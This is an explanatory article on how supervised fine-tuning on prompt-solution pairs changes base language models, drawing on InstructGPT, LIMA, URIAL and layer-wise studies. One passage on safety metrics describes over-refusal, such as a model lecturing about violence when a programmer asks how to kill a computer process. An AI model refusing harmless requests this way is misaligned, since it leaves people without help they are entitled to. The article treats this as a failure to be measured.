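# Why fine-tuning on instructions paired with correct solutions makes language models more usable and safer

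## What an instruction dataset is and what it is meant to fix

An instruction dataset is a collection of task prompts, each paired with a solution that a language model should learn to give. A prompt may ask for a summary, a short program or an explanation of a medical symptom, and the solution is a text that does this well. Developers train a model on these pairs after a much longer round of training on general text. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning when the dataset covers many kinds of task, and most chatbots have gone through it. It is meant to make the model more usable and safer. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the example solutions, because other kinds of training usually follow and the best-known results measure the combined effect.

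### What pretraining leaves undone

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters (billions of them in a large model) so that it gives high probability to the tokens that follow in an enormous body of text. Much of that text usually comes from web pages, along with textbooks, academic papers and code. The result is called a base model. To generate text, a program gives the model some opening text, picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

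A base model can do a surprising amount just by continuing text. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, gives the example of an opening sentence that introduces an article on Florida's alligators, their habitat, diet and so on. A good base model will continue from that sentence and produce the article. But when a user types a request instead of an opening, the likely continuation is not always an answer. The web has many lists of questions, so, as Patel points out, a base model may respond to a question with more questions.

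The best-known illustration comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a version of its base model GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt in French asking for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more prompts instead of a story. They asked for stories about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods and ends up inside one of their tales, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. The French is fluent and the themes fit, but no frog appears. The output is a plausible continuation of a page of creative-writing exercises.

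Other samples in the same paper follow the pattern. Asked to turn a stuffed-zucchini recipe into a shopping list, GPT-3 wrote the recipe's next step, which was to bake for 20 to 25 minutes. Asked what a certain list does in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options and picked none. Ouyang and colleagues chose the frog and code prompts to make a point, but they did not select among the replies. The samples therefore show that GPT-3 can fail in this way but give little evidence of how often it does. GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.

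OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to safely do what a user wants. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that better pretraining text would not close this gap. For example, textbooks deliberately print wrong answers to explain the mistake, so a base model that has learned from excellent textbooks may complete a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong. They found such passages in a public pretraining corpus, including a worked example of a common error in supply-and-demand reasoning. They see a base model's correct answers, even reliable ones, as a by-product of generating plausible text.

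That account of what pretraining aims at is persuasive, but it leaves open what a base model can do when the opening text makes a good answer the likely continuation. Ouyang and colleagues held a contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a user's request so that GPT-3 would treat it as an instruction. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a few tokens in the right place can start step-by-step reasoning in a base model, and that different tokens lead to quite different responses to safety-related requests. So at least part of the purpose of an instruction dataset is to change how the model responds by default. Without it, users have to write a request as the start of a document that would contain the answer, and few want to do that or know how.

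Since GPT-3 was released in 2020, base models have become less likely to be trained only on ordinary human text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately added instruction data to the later part of pretraining for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Even when developers don't do this, text written by other chatbots may have entered the corpus, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) does not rule this out for the Llama and Mistral base models. *FineInstructions* (2026) goes furthest, with a method that rewrites ordinary pretraining documents as instructions and answers. It produces about three pairs per document, and the larger of its two datasets has some 300 billion tokens. A recent base model might well answer the frog prompt with a story. A before-and-after comparison on such a model therefore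 misses some of the effect of instruction data, which was already present before fine-tuning.

### What the data looks like and who writes it

A demonstration is a prompt paired with its solution. In one example from the InstructGPT dataset, the prompt defines serendipity as "the occurrence and development of events by chance in a happy or beneficial way", followed by the instruction "Use the word in a sentence." A paid labeller wrote the solution: "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." Given the same prompt, GPT-3 wrote a string of new definitions of serendipity, each followed by the same instruction.

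Before training, developers put each pair into a fixed template, with one special marker before the prompt and another before the solution. Training then raises the probability of the solution given the prompt. Chan and colleagues stress that the text after the second marker is always supposed to be a successful response, a property that textbooks lack.

The writers for InstructGPT were about 40 contractors, whom Ouyang and colleagues hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts. Some came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's web interface. The contractors wrote others, because people who used plain GPT-3 seldom phrased their input as an instruction and the project needed a first supply. The contractors had to work out what the person behind each prompt wanted, and skip the prompt if they could not tell.

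The solutions can contain errors. One prompt asks for a positive and a negative trend from a news passage about American unemployment. The labeller wrote that weekly jobless claims rose from 860,000, but the figure in the passage is 866,000. The error is small, but it appears in one of only five demonstrations that the paper prints in full.

Researchers sometimes write demonstrations themselves. Others come from public forums, where a question with a good answer is already in the right format. Both methods are slow, or at least limited in how much they can supply. Patel describes the obvious alternative of having a model write several responses to each prompt, then training on the best one. People can pick out a good response much faster than they can write one, and a second model can do the picking instead.

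Models now write a large share of the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which takes its fine-tuning data from the Olmo 3 project, reports 2.1 million examples in the supervised stage. About 228,000 of them teach the use of software tools, 186,000 concern algorithms in Python, and 137,000 teach the model to follow precise instructions. Forty contractors could not have written that many examples by hand in a reasonable time. For the Olmo 3 models that reason at length before they answer, Ettinger and colleagues relied on synthetic solutions with the reasoning written out. An "instruction dataset" can therefore be a few thousand careful human answers or a few million machine-written ones, and a finding about the first kind may not hold for the second.

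### Where supervised fine-tuning sits

Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining, and it normally starts with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training comes next. It uses judgements of which of several responses to a prompt is better to make the preferred kind more probable, either directly or, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), through a reward model trained to predict those judgements. The last stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026).

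InstructGPT went through SFT and then RLHF. Olmo 3 went through all three stages in the order above. This order is customary for good reasons, but not required. Ettinger and colleagues also trained experimental models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training on demonstrations. According to course slides by Lambert and Timbers, some newer recipes run SFT and reinforcement learning separately for each speciality, such as mathematics or coding, because combining them all in a single run improves some abilities at the expense of others.

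A released model has usually been through every training stage, so comparing it with its base model measures the effects of the later stages as well as those of the demonstrations. To see what the demonstrations do, it is more useful to compare the base model with the model right after SFT.

### What "usable" and "safe" mean in practice

The first of two common measures of usability is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's response to another's. The judges may be people or, in cheaper tests, another language model. A win rate depends on the opposing model and on the judges' taste. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they acknowledge that a labeller may misjudge what the person who wrote a prompt wanted.

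IFEval, the other common measure, is a benchmark that avoids relying on taste by using instructions a program can check, such as a word limit. This makes it narrow, since a response can meet the word limit and be useless in every other respect. Some recent models are also trained on similar instructions. The Olmo 3 data contains a large block of precise instructions, and the training recipe in *OLMo-Detect* includes prompts with IFEval-style constraints during reinforcement learning. A high score from such a model may reflect this training.

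Safety is harder to measure. Ouyang and colleagues first had labellers mark whether a response was potentially harmful, but stopped because the labellers had to guess too much about how the response would be used. For example, toxic text does damage when a public chatbot produces it, but can also help train a filter that detects toxicity. The researchers instead asked narrower questions, such as whether a response was inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrated a protected group or contained violent content, and added public tests for toxicity, bias and false statements. These measures are reasonable, but none of them directly counts how often a model helps with a request it should refuse.

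That last quantity, the rate of harmful responses, is the share of harmful requests to which a model supplies the harmful content. A model that refuses everything would score zero, so over-refusal must be measured too. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process on a computer and the model responds with a lecture about violence. A safe model, as the term is used here, has low rates of both.

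Even the pair can be misleading for a base model. One prompt in the InstructGPT samples is a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 replied with a list of other questions, including how to get away with murder, but gave no advice on theft. A count of harmful responses would score this in GPT-3's favour, although the reply doesn't resemble a refusal and a slightly different prompt might have drawn out the advice.

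### Four claims in one

The statement that training on prompts with correct solutions makes models more usable and safer packs together four claims:

1. The demonstrations improve instruction following.
2. The improvement reaches kinds of task that the dataset does not contain.
3. The solutions have to be correct for this to work.
4. The demonstrations make the model safer.

Each needs its own test. The first test compares a base model with the same model after SFT alone. The base model should get a well-chosen opening text, since otherwise the test only shows that a bare request is a poor way to use it. The second test leaves whole categories of task out of the dataset and evaluates the model on those categories. Held-out examples of familiar tasks are not enough, and neither is IFEval if the training data contains many word limits.

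People tend to assume the third claim without checking it. Testing it requires training a model on solutions with deliberate errors. If the model still follows instructions just as well, it learned to do so from the form of the solutions rather than their correctness, and errors like the labeller's 860,000 hardly matter for usability, though they may affect accuracy.

The fourth can fail while the first succeeds, because a model that follows instructions will also follow harmful ones. OpenAI warned in 2022 that training for instruction following might make its models easier to misuse. The risk depends largely on whether the dataset contains refusals. The usual remedy, as Patel describes it, is to include dangerous questions with a polite "no" as the solution. A fair test therefore has to report how the dataset's solutions respond to harmful requests, and count harmful responses and over-refusals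 before and after fine-tuning.

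## How training on prompts and solutions changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on next-token prediction, as pretraining does, but changes the text, the markers around it and which tokens count toward the loss. A few thousand examples can turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions, even after it has processed billions of pages in pretraining. The arithmetic of the training step explains much of this effect.

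### One training step

In one InstructGPT demonstration, the prompt defines serendipity and asks for a sentence, and the labeller supplies one about running into Margaret. The template puts one marker before the prompt, another before the solution, and a third after the solution to end the turn. For these markers, developers add new tokens to the vocabulary that ordinary typing cannot produce. Plain strings such as "User:" and "Model:" would almost work, but Patel points out that someone may want to ask about those strings, and a new turn would then seem to begin in the middle of the question.

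The end marker matters because a base model hasn't been specifically trained to stop after an answer. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations and put a new end-of-turn token after every turn. They used a new token because the one that marks the end of a text in pretraining might have carried other meanings. When the fine-tuned model produces the new token, the program stops generating. The model learns when to stop by learning to predict this token, just as it learns to predict the other tokens in the solution.

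The model then processes the whole sequence and computes next-token probabilities at each position. The loss for the demonstration is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt with its markers, yₜ is the token at position t of the solution, and the sum runs over the solution, including the end marker. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is measured in nats. A solution token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it probability 1, and adds 0.69 nats if the model gives it probability 0.5. If the model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each solution token would add 10.37 nats.

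The model predicts each token from the labeller's preceding text, even where it would have written something else, so it gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes.

The prompt's tokens serve as context but are not counted in the loss, since the aim is a model that writes answers rather than requests. The program uses the markers to find where to start counting, as *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* describes. Leaving out the prompt is a convention that developers can depart from. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) tests a version that also counts the prompt's tokens. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model to judge win rates, the gain over the usual loss tended to be larger for datasets with long instructions and short solutions, and smaller for datasets with more examples. One plausible reason is that a small set of short solutions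 is easy to memorise, and counting the extra tokens makes that harder.

Each training step ends with an update to the model's parameters. The network gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a fixed function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The gradient of the loss pushes the logit of the solution's token up by 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and pushes every other token's logit down by that token's own probability. A solution token that the model already assigned a probability of 0.99 therefore has almost no effect, while one at 0.01 has nearly the largest effect possible. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a neural network, works back through the layers to calculate how each parameter affects the loss, and the optimiser moves each parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers it.

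Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,000 demonstrations in batches of 32. Each epoch, or pass through the demonstrations, therefore took about 31 updates, and the full run of 15 epochs took fewer than 500.

### What the loss measures

Suppose that the people who write the dataset respond to a prompt x with the solution y with probability q(y|x). Over many demonstrations, the average loss approaches −Σ q(y|x) log p(y|x), where the sum now runs over all possible solutions. Adding and subtracting Σ q log q splits this into two parts:

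average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first part, H(q) = −Σ q log q, is the entropy of the solutions, which measures how much the writers' solutions vary. The second, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q/p), is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the writers' distribution to the model's. It is zero only when the model gives every solution the same probability as the writers do. Training changes only p, so H(q) is constant and minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence.

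Ideally, then, supervised fine-tuning produces a model that faithfully imitates whoever wrote the solutions. If one labeller in ten would copy the jobless figure wrongly, a perfectly trained model would copy it wrongly one time in ten, because the formula depends on the correct answer only through what the writers chose to write.

The direction of the divergence also matters, because KL(q ‖ p) grows without limit as the model's probability for a solution the writers produce approaches zero. Patel notes that it grows far less when the model places probability on responses nobody would write. Demonstrations therefore push a model to cover everything in the dataset, but they discourage bad responses only indirectly, because probabilities must add to one. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, so it can lower the probability of a bad one directly.

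### A toy model of the change

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, which leaves out nearly everything except the change from continuing a page to answering a request. Suppose that a base model, given a bare request, answers it with probability w = 0.05 and continues the page with probability 0.95, perhaps by writing more requests. Let a(y|x) be the probability of the solution y when the model is answering, and c(y|x) its probability when the model is continuing the page. The overall probability of the solution is

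p(y|x) = w·a(y|x) + (1 − w)·c(y|x)

Let w depend on a single logit z through w = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so that w = 0.05 corresponds to z = −2.94. Training in the toy model can change z and nothing else. Differentiating log p(y|x) with respect to z gives the push that one demonstration exerts:

push on z = r − w, where r = w·a(y|x) / p(y|x)

Here r is the probability, after seeing the solution, that it came from the answering mode. For a real solution r is close to 1, because a page of exercises rarely continues with a solution like the finished sentence about Margaret. The push therefore starts at about 0.95, close to its maximum, and fades as w rises. If the dataset paired requests with further requests instead, r would be near 0 and training would lower z.

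Raising z by 5 multiplies the odds of an answer by e⁵, or about 148. The odds rise from 1:19 to nearly 8:1, which puts w at about 0.89, so a user gets an answer almost nine times in ten instead of one time in twenty.

Increasing w barely lowers the loss. When c(y|x) is negligible, the loss on a solution is −log w − log a(y|x), and only the first term changes. Even if training raised w from 0.05 to 1, the loss would fall by only ln 20, or about 3 nats, which is 0.015 nats per token over a 200-token solution.

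In the toy model, fine-tuning makes the most difference to the first few tokens. Suppose that each opening token of a solution is ten times as likely in the answering mode as in the continuing mode. The untuned model's odds of being in the answering mode then rise from 1:19 to 10:19 after one such token, 100:19 (a probability of 0.84) after two, and 1000:19 (0.98) after three. After that, the untuned model continues much as the tuned one would, because the text so far is plainly an answer. If real fine-tuning resembles the toy model, it should mostly change the beginnings of responses.

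So far z has been specific to one prompt. Suppose instead that all prompts share most of it, as a general tendency to treat the text between the markers as a request. Demonstrations on any subject would then push the shared part in the same direction, while their pushes on particular facts and phrasings would differ and partly cancel. Training on recipes and summaries would make the model answer questions about code too, which would explain why instruction tuning transfers to new tasks. A small dataset would also have a large effect, because the demonstrations would have one quantity to move instead of one for each kind of task.

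*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) provides some direct evidence for a shared quantity of this sort. It describes base models fine-tuned on a single narrow task. In comparisons against a model fine-tuned on the LIMA dataset, these models won much more often than untuned base models did, even though they had not been trained on general requests. Training on responses alone also produced instruction following, as did a small rule-based adapter. These results would be hard to explain if a model had to learn to follow instructions separately for each task. The responses were not especially good, which also fits the toy model, in which z determines whether the model answers and the quality of the answer depends on a(y|x).

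Real fine-tuning changes a(y|x). It affects tone, length and which facts the model mentions, and enough demonstrations in mathematics may also change how the model works out a result. The toy model is useful for understanding the shift to answering, but it doesn't describe these other effects.

### Why validation loss is a poor guide

Further training on instruction data can improve a model's responses even after its validation loss starts to rise. Developers commonly compute this loss during training, on examples they have kept out of the training data. A rise is the usual sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has started to memorise its training examples, and the usual advice is to stop there. Ouyang and colleagues found that their supervised InstructGPT models overfitted by this measure after one epoch, yet further epochs improved the responses.

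In LIMA, too, response quality improved while perplexity on held-out solutions got worse. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so higher is worse. Zhou and colleagues stopped relying on perplexity and picked the final version by hand from those saved between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts.

The toy model suggests how validation loss can rise while a model becomes far more useful. Suppose that repeated passes over the training data make the model overconfident about particular phrasings, which raises its loss on an unseen solution by 0.05 nats per token. Over 200 tokens, the loss rises by 10 nats, more than three times the largest reduction that switching to answering could bring. Most of the loss comes from differences between the model's wording and the labeller's, which do not matter to a user.

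This doesn't explain why responses keep improving into the fifth epoch or later, since the change to answering should come early. The later improvement may come from a difference between training and use. In training, the context is always text that someone wrote carefully, but in use it includes what the model has written so far, so a single slip can spoil everything after it. Suppose the model has a 1% chance at each token of going off task, for instance by starting a new exercise. Over 200 tokens, 87% of responses would contain a slip. If the chance fell to 0.1%, only 18% would. The average loss would improve by just 0.009 nats per token, which slight overconfidence on other tokens could easily offset.

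That second explanation is a conjecture, and the two observations do not test it. Either way, validation loss is weak evidence of how much fine-tuning improved a model, so someone has to read or rate the responses.

### Which tokens change in real models

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured token by token how fine-tuning changes a model. They had a fine-tuned model respond to a prompt, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and response so far, and checked where it ranked the fine-tuned model's choice. They called a token unshifted if the base model also ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

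Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its fine-tuned version, Llama-2-7B-chat, on 1,000 prompts. Of the tokens the chat model produced, 77.7% were the base model's top-ranked token and 92.2% were among its top three. The chat model had been through RLHF as well as supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of demonstrations. But the study also compared two pairs in which the fine-tuned model had only supervised training, Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. The share of tokens outside the base model's top three was similarly low in those pairs, at roughly 5 to 7%, and many of these tokens were the same as in the first pair.

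Most of the shifted tokens shape the response without carrying its information. "Thank" and "Hello" open it politely, "Here" leads into a list, and "However" and "Remember" introduce a caution or a closing reminder. Words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", also shifted often. In one example, where the answer was the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length all came at unshifted positions. The base model could also produce this answer fluently once the researchers supplied the opening words "Thank you for asking! The".

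The shift shrank over the course of the response, as the toy model suggests it would. Soon after the fifth token, the fine-tuned model's choice ranked on average within the base model's top five. Near the end, the base model's probability for the chosen token could be close to 1. Part of this decline would happen anyway, because any text becomes easier to predict as more of it is available.

Lin and colleagues take the results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that fine-tuning mainly selects a format for knowledge the model already has. But the percentages are easy to over-read, because the base model always started from the fine-tuned model's text, so the test doesn't show what the base model would have written on its own. The label "stylistic" also understates the importance of the shifted tokens, especially for safety, because a single one near the start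 can decide the whole response. The token "sorry" leads to a refusal and "To" may lead to instructions for theft, although everything after either word might count as unshifted.

Most tokens in any text are easy to predict from what precedes them, such as the second half of a word or the "of" after "because". Two models could therefore differ on every important decision and still produce mostly the same tokens. There is good evidence that the facts in ordinary answers were already available to the base model. The evidence is weaker for long calculations, where a few tokens determine the result but would barely affect an average over all tokens.

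### Similar behaviour from a prompt alone

If the base model already has the knowledge and mostly needs a suitable opening, a prompt should be able to supply one. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It places a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before the user's request. The text gives a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three example requests with answers.

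One request is about types of renewable energy, and another is about how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. In the third, the user wants the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer expresses sympathy, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests better ways to deal with the theft. All the answers use ChatGPT's style, with an engaging restatement of the question, a numbered list where one fits, and a short summary.

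For the evaluation, GPT-4 rated responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated the safety of responses to 200 harmful or provocative requests. The averages over all six aspects, from Lin and colleagues, were:

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL, three examples | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.46 (Vicuna, SFT); 4.47 (chat, RLHF) |
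| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (Instruct, SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (chat, RLHF) |

The prompt closed most of the gap between Llama-2-7B and its fine-tuned versions. The other two base models scored slightly higher with the prompt than with fine-tuning. Mistral-7B had almost the same average, 4.64, with another set of three examples, so the result did not depend on one lucky choice of examples.

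The style of the examples seems to have mattered a great deal. With plainly written examples and no description of the assistant, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. Its average rose to 3.72 when a search program picked the examples most similar to each request from a collection of 800,000, but that was still well below its score with the three fixed answers. URIAL adds the description and the polished style together, so these comparisons do not separate their effects.

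Safety changed the most. Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 with the simple template, 1.97 with the plain examples and 4.29 with URIAL. A longer version of URIAL with eight examples, including an extra one on safety, raised the safety score to 4.97 but lowered helpfulness from 4.22 to 4.08. So even a base model can respond cautiously when the preceding text gives it a pattern to follow, though it shows little caution by default.

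In the toy model, a prompt like URIAL's has the same effect as a change in z. Raising z by 5 multiplies the odds of answering, rather than continuing the page, by about 148. Three examples in a prompt would do the same if each multiplied those odds by 5.3, because 5.3 cubed is about 148. The prompt's effect lasts only while its text is in the context, whereas fine-tuning makes the change permanent.

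Part of URIAL's advantage in these scores may come from the judge, GPT-4, favouring the style of OpenAI's models, which the examples copied. Human comparisons agreed with the GPT-based judgements 87.8% of the time, but people may also be swayed by friendly openings and tidy lists. Many scores are so close to the maximum of 5 that a difference of 0.07, as with Llama-2-70B, means little. The open models also remained weak at coding and mathematics under URIAL, and Lin and colleagues do not recommend it as a general replacement for fine-tuning.

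Unlike fine-tuning, prompting cannot damage the model. Lin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning Llama-13B on one instruction dataset cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 42.5 to 30.3. Another dataset cut its score on a set of reasoning problems from 36.9 to 2.8. A drop that large may come more from a change in how the model answers than from lost knowledge. For example, the model may now give a short answer without working through the problem. The user still gets worse answers, because the way of answering that a dataset teaches can interfere with abilities the base model already had.

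### How much the instruction weighs

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, studied how models process instructions by comparing LLaMA with Vicuna, a LLaMA model after supervised fine-tuning. They also ran some of the tests on a pair of Mistral models. They defined the importance of a prompt word for a response word as the drop in the response word's probability when the prompt word is removed. Removing words one at a time would take too long, so they estimated the drop from gradients. They combined these estimates into a score that is high when a prompt word influences many parts of the response.

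One prompt contained an email and asked about its tone. Both models began by repeating the email, but only Vicuna went on to describe the tone. The instruction words also influenced Vicuna's response more than LLaMA's. Their average influence score was higher for Vicuna than for LLaMA on all three sets of prompts (1.13 vs. 0.94, 1.56 vs. 1.27, and 1.34 vs. 1.18). The score was also higher when Vicuna followed the instruction than when it did not.

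These differences are moderate, between about 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations. They also partly reflect the behaviour they are meant to explain, because each model was scored on its own responses, and a response that copies out an email will depend more on the email than on the instruction. A stricter test would compare the two models on the same responses.

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) gives models the same sentences with and without an instruction in front. It measures how much the instruction changes the models' attention, the mechanism a network uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In LLaMA, the effect of the instruction weakened in the deeper layers. In Vicuna and Alpaca, which are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, it grew stronger there. Meaningless text in front of the sentence did not produce this pattern, so the fine-tuned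 models were responding to more than the presence of extra words.

Wu and colleagues also examined the attention heads, the separate units that carry out this mechanism in each layer. They listed the pairs of words that each head links most strongly and checked how the lists changed for 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify". Among heads in the first eight of LLaMA's 32 layers whose links to an instruction verb changed, an average of 66% gained links rather than lost them. For ordinary verbs the figure was about 50%, as expected if gains and losses were equally common. The Mistral pair gave similar figures for those layers, 69% and 53%. Neither family showed a statistically clear difference in the later layers.

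Fine-tuning only slightly changed the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately and which many researchers regard as a store of learned patterns. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to label the main patterns stored there. After fine-tuning, the share relevant to writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5%, and the share relevant to translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly redirects what the model learned in pretraining, though a chatbot's labels are an imprecise way to measure differences of one or two percentage points.

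*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) identifies the 20 attention heads that do most to convey a task when the prompt states it as an instruction, and the 20 that do most when the prompt gives worked examples. The two sets shared only 7 heads in one size of Llama 3 model and 4 in another. Post-training moved the instruction-specific heads to about the same depth as the example heads, which changed little. So prompting with examples, as URIAL does, and fine-tuning a model to follow bare instructions may produce similar responses in partly different ways. Post-training of these models involved more than demonstrations, so supervised fine-tuning may not be responsible for the whole shift.

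### Which layers change

A model's layers process text in order, and the last layer's output directly determines the probabilities of the next token. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined which layers supervised fine-tuning changes. They used Mistral-7B and OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because few other developers release a version that has had only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining.

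Fine-tuning changed the upper layers most. Zhao and colleagues compared the internal representations of the largest OLMo 2 model before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 by the final layer. In a separate training run on the 13-billion-parameter model, the parameters of the last layer changed about twice as much as those of the early layers.

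Zhao and colleagues got better results from training some of the middle layers than from training the top ones, although the evidence above might suggest the opposite. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by freezing the original parameters and training small additions to them. They divided each model into five blocks of layers and put the additions in some blocks only, keeping the number of trainable parameters about the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 28% with additions in every layer and 37.5% with additions in the second block alone. For the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, training the best choice of middle blocks raised scores by about three points. The smallest model scored 19% with additions in every layer but only 13.5% with additions in the top block alone.

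The layers near the top change most, but they are not the best ones to train. Both findings can be true because the size of a change is a poor measure of its importance. A small change in a middle layer passes through every layer above it and can grow, so representations near the top would differ even if the top layers' parameters had stayed the same. Much of the conversion from internal state to word choice also happens in the top layers. When Zhao and colleagues tried to predict the next token directly from intermediate layers of the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers and then climbed steeply. A new preference for "Here" or "Thank" would naturally show up in those later layers. Training the middle layers instead leaves several layers above them to use the change.

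However, the mathematics scores do not establish which layers are responsible for instruction following. Solving a school problem takes several steps of calculation, and the layers best suited to improving it may not be the ones that make a model answer instead of continuing the text. Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models, which tests more directly what each block contributes. But in their MMLU example, the scores changed by only 0.001 to 0.003, too little to support a conclusion. A better test would train different blocks on a broad instruction dataset and compare how well the resulting models follow new instructions.

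Representations that look similar before and after fine-tuning may also differ in detail. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 through fine-tuning, while the finer features extracted from them diverged much further. However, the experiment used four narrow tasks and a one-billion-parameter model that was already instruction-tuned.

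## What the demonstrations added in InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the founding experiment for the claim that example solutions make a language model more useful, but its best-known results come from a model trained on both demonstrations and preferences. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations, and report its scores in their charts and appendix. Labellers liked this version less than the final model, but it made up far less information.

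### The data and the models

The experiment used GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. At each size, Ouyang and colleagues compared:

- GPT-3 with only the user's prompt
- GPT-3 with a crafted text placed before the prompt
- the SFT model, which is GPT-3 after training on the demonstrations
- a model trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model
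- InstructGPT itself, the final model, which had the same reinforcement learning with some pretraining text mixed in to protect older abilities

The demonstration dataset had 12,725 training prompts. Customers submitted 1,430 of them, and the contractors wrote the other 11,295, or 89%. By contrast, most of the reward model's roughly 33,000 training prompts came from customers, as did all of the roughly 31,000 prompts used for reinforcement learning.

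The dataset contained fewer separate tasks than prompts. Labellers often wrote one instruction, such as to give the sentiment of a tweet, along with several tweets and their correct labels. The researchers turned each set into several training prompts, each showing a different selection of the examples and asking for one more label. This helps explain why the labellers' prompts were long, at 437 tokens on average, and their solutions short. The median solution was 18 tokens for labellers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. The solutions total about 620,000 tokens, calculated from the average lengths and counts and including the validation set, which is about as much text as five novels.

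The paper's breakdown of uses covers the reward model's prompts, of which 45.6% were open-ended generation, 12.4% open questions, 11.2% brainstorming and 8.4% chat. The demonstrations probably had a different mix. Labellers marked 27.4% of the demonstration prompts as closed-domain, meaning that the answer should use only information in the prompt, compared with 19.4% of the reward model's prompts. Only 0.9% of the demonstration prompts had sensitive content, compared with 6.9% of the reward model's. Most of the demonstrated solutions were also under 20 words long, so the dataset can't consist largely of stories and advertisements.

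Supervised training on the demonstrations ran for 16 epochs. For the largest model, it took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), about 0.13% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Training the final model took 60 petaflop/s-days.

The SFT model is an imperfect test of what demonstrations add. The researchers saved several versions during training and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, so preference judgements had a small part in choosing it. Reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model, trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Several other starting points gave similar results, so the gap between the SFT model and the final model is still a reasonable estimate of what the later training added.

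### Which responses labellers preferred

The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. The demonstration prompts were mostly written by labellers and had a median length of 283 tokens, compared with 49 for the test prompts. To score well, the SFT model therefore had to transfer some of what it learned from the labellers' tasks to the customers', although the labellers had based some of their prompts on uses that customers described when they applied for access.

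Labellers compared each model's responses with those of the largest SFT model, and rated every response from 1 to 7. Ouyang and colleagues found that plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with the crafted text did better, the SFT model did better still, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did best. Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to these preferences.

The demonstrations therefore improved on GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a helpful opening text. The researchers chose that text in a one-hour contest scored by the reward model, so its quality is uncertain. A better one might have narrowed the gap, as URIAL's later results suggest.

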